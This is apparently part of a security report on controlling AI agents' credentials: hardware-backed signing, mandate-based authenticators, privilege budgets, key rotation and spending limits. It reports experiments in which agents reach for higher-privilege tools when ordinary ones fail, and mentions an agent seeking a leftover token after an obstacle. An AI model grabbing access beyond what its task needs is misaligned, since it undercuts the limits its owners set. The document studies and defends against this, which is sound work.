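A hardware keystore, such as a security chip or smart card, creates a private key and never releases it. Software sends the keystore data to sign and gets back only the signature. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) applies this to agents that sign code changes and software releases or log in to servers, and tests the design with a software substitute and a physical security chip. The chip prevents the key from being copied, but a hijacked agent can still use the key to sign a harmful change, so the design adds further checks.

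In *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes a more complete system modelled on passkeys. A separate program, the authenticator, uses the computer's security chip to create a different key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a person reads a mandate and signs it with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions allowed, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

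When the agent attempts an action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement containing the service's name, the action, and a one-time challenge from the service. If the signature and mandate are valid, the service issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. The software running the agent, not the model, supplies the service's name from the live connection. A fraudulent website therefore cannot obtain a signature that the real service would accept, even if it deceives the model.

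For riskier actions, such as publishing a package, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone for approval. The approval covers only that action and works only once.

Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements. The paper compares the design with five past incidents and predicts that it would have blocked three, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained two, including the 2025 GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The prediction for Nx assumes that no credentials remain on the disk. A developer who adopts the authenticator could still have old tokens and a cryptocurrency wallet there, and the Nx malware looked for both.

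The authenticator also has to verify which program is requesting a signature, and most desktop operating systems offer no reliable way to do this. Malware running under the same account as the agent might impersonate it and request signatures without copying the key. Requiring fresh approval for the riskiest actions would still protect them.

### When agents choose more access than they need

A broker or security chip enforces permissions that someone else chose. Within those permissions, an agent may still choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simulated tasks. In each, the agent could choose among three ordinary tools and three with greater privileges, and any of the six could complete the task. An ordinary tool could fail temporarily, for example with a connection error.

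Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also started looking for a token after it hit an obstacle.

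In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose showing agents the cost of the access they request. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more from a separate program, within limits that its owner has set. The loan uses up a budget that refills over time. When the loan expires or the budget runs out, the program withdraws the extra permissions, whether or not the agent cooperates. The cost per minute is:

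*cost* = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

The sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of those three and 3 when it has two. The program always refuses the third.

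Suppose an agent has to repair a public project and can already read public issues, which are untrusted text. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to send information out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In the paper's example, the agent reads for six minutes, writes for six at a rate slightly above 12, and then gives up both permissions, having used 93 units. If it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

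The example also includes a hijacked agent, which reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The program blocks it from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues generated these results with a simulation and describe them as an illustration. They have not built the system. Its guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can reach goes through the program that lends permissions. An agent using a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would bypass it.

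A separate experiment tested one part of the idea, whether agents choose better when they can see each tool's privileges. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models, for 27,456 runs including variants. Each ordinary tool failed the first time and worked the second. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions rose most.

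| What the agent was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant labels (response times) | 42.5% | 19.5% |
| Labels showing each tool's privileges | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels alone halved the rate in the first column but barely changed the second. The model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction told the model to retry first, which probably explains much of the instruction's larger effect. With GPT-5.2, the instruction alone produced a slightly higher rate of safe completions than the combination, 68.9% against 65.8%.

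Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but finished only 19.9% of tasks without extra help because it usually stopped and reported the errors. These rates come from tasks designed to fail at first. When nothing failed, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. Newer models may behave differently. The experiment didn't enforce a budget or refuse any requests, so those parts of the proposal are untested.

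### Limiting the damage after a theft

GitGuardian's test of ARTEX showed that a key deleted from a file stays in Git's history and keeps working until the owner revokes it at the service that issued it. Rewriting the history would not remove the key from copies other people have already downloaded.

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one, which stops a thief only if the owner also revokes the old one. A broker makes this easier to automate because the new key only has to go in one place. If a company rotates a key every 24 hours, a stolen copy works for at most a day, and for 12 hours on average if the theft happens at a random time. Because attackers' agents can use a key within minutes, rotation mainly limits how long misuse lasts.

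Rotation can also interrupt work. When Docker's broker fetches a key from an outside password store, it reuses that key for 55 minutes by default. If the owner revokes the old key during that time, the agent's requests may fail until the broker fetches the new one. For routine rotation, the owner can keep both keys valid for an hour. After a leak, revoking the old key immediately is safer, even though it may interrupt work.

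Deletion locks like Azure's and deletion delays like Railway's protect data from being deleted while a stolen or misused key still works, but they don't prevent copying. If a service has neither, a broker can block deletion requests. Anthropic's broker, for example, can limit a credential to read-only request methods. But Haulos's experience with GraphQL shows that a broker may have to inspect a request's contents to detect a harmful command.

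Companies can also remove access from agents that nobody uses, which made up a large share of the agents in Arrakis's data. Suspending an agent's access is safer than deleting the agent, since someone may need it again for a quarterly report. If a broker holds all the agent's keys, the company can suspend them by disabling one entry. Otherwise, someone has to find and revoke each key separately.

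### The METR theft with a broker

At METR, a broker on a separate machine would have kept the key secret, but the attacker could still have sent requests through the researcher's machine. Had the broker run on the researcher's machine, an attacker who could log in there might have copied the real key.

The attacker spent an average of roughly $28,600 in stolen credits a day. The table uses invented limits to show how much the attacker might have spent under different safeguards if METR had still taken 21 days to notice.

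| Safeguard | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| Broker alone | Up to about $600,000 |
| Broker and daily key rotation | Up to about $600,000, because the broker would add each new key to the attacker's requests |
| Broker and a limit of $500 a day for this machine | $10,500 |
| Broker and a total of $2,000 until a person renews it | $2,000 |

A spending limit closes most of the gap. METR could not set one with the provider, but a broker could have counted usage and priced it at list rates, even though METR's credits were free. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker that already limits the number and size of requests, which would control spending less precisely.

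METR has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of its credentials and begun monitoring for unusual key usage. An alert needs someone to act on it, while a fixed spending limit works even if nobody is watching. But a fixed limit can stop a legitimate evaluation, so METR could set a high one for its main evaluation systems and a low one for a researcher's personal dashboard.

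### Delay, approvals and unsupported services

A broker adds a step to every request. *CapSeal* (2026) compared several brokers with direct access and found that direct access was fastest and CapSeal's own broker was second. An agent usually spends seconds waiting for its model, so a short delay at the broker may hardly matter. A broker failure matters more because it stops every agent that depends on the broker. For example, if part of OpenClaw's broker fails, the broker blocks protected requests until someone restarts the program.

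Waiting for a person can take much longer, and people who approve too many requests stop reading them. *Agent Authenticator* requires fresh approval only for actions the mandate lists. Parkinson and colleagues would group requests, so the owner in their simulated attack sees one request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate ones. An unusual request of that size should be easier to notice, but nobody has tested either approach with users.

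Some services and programs work only partly with a broker, or not at all. *Security*, the documentation for a small project called agent-smith, says that its agents still hold a real GitHub token, because Git encodes credentials before sending them and the project's broker can't find a placeholder in the encoded text. OpenClaw's broker can decode that kind of login, so better software can fix this case. But OpenClaw's broker can't insert keys into messages sent over WebSocket, a type of continuous connection, or into connections from programs that accept only the service's own certificate.

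Hardware keys are harder to adopt, because the service has to accept signatures in place of an ordinary key. For services that don't, *Agent Authenticator* proposes a broker that holds the ordinary token as a fallback. If the broker can't handle the service's login either, the company has to give the agent a real key or keep the agent off that service.
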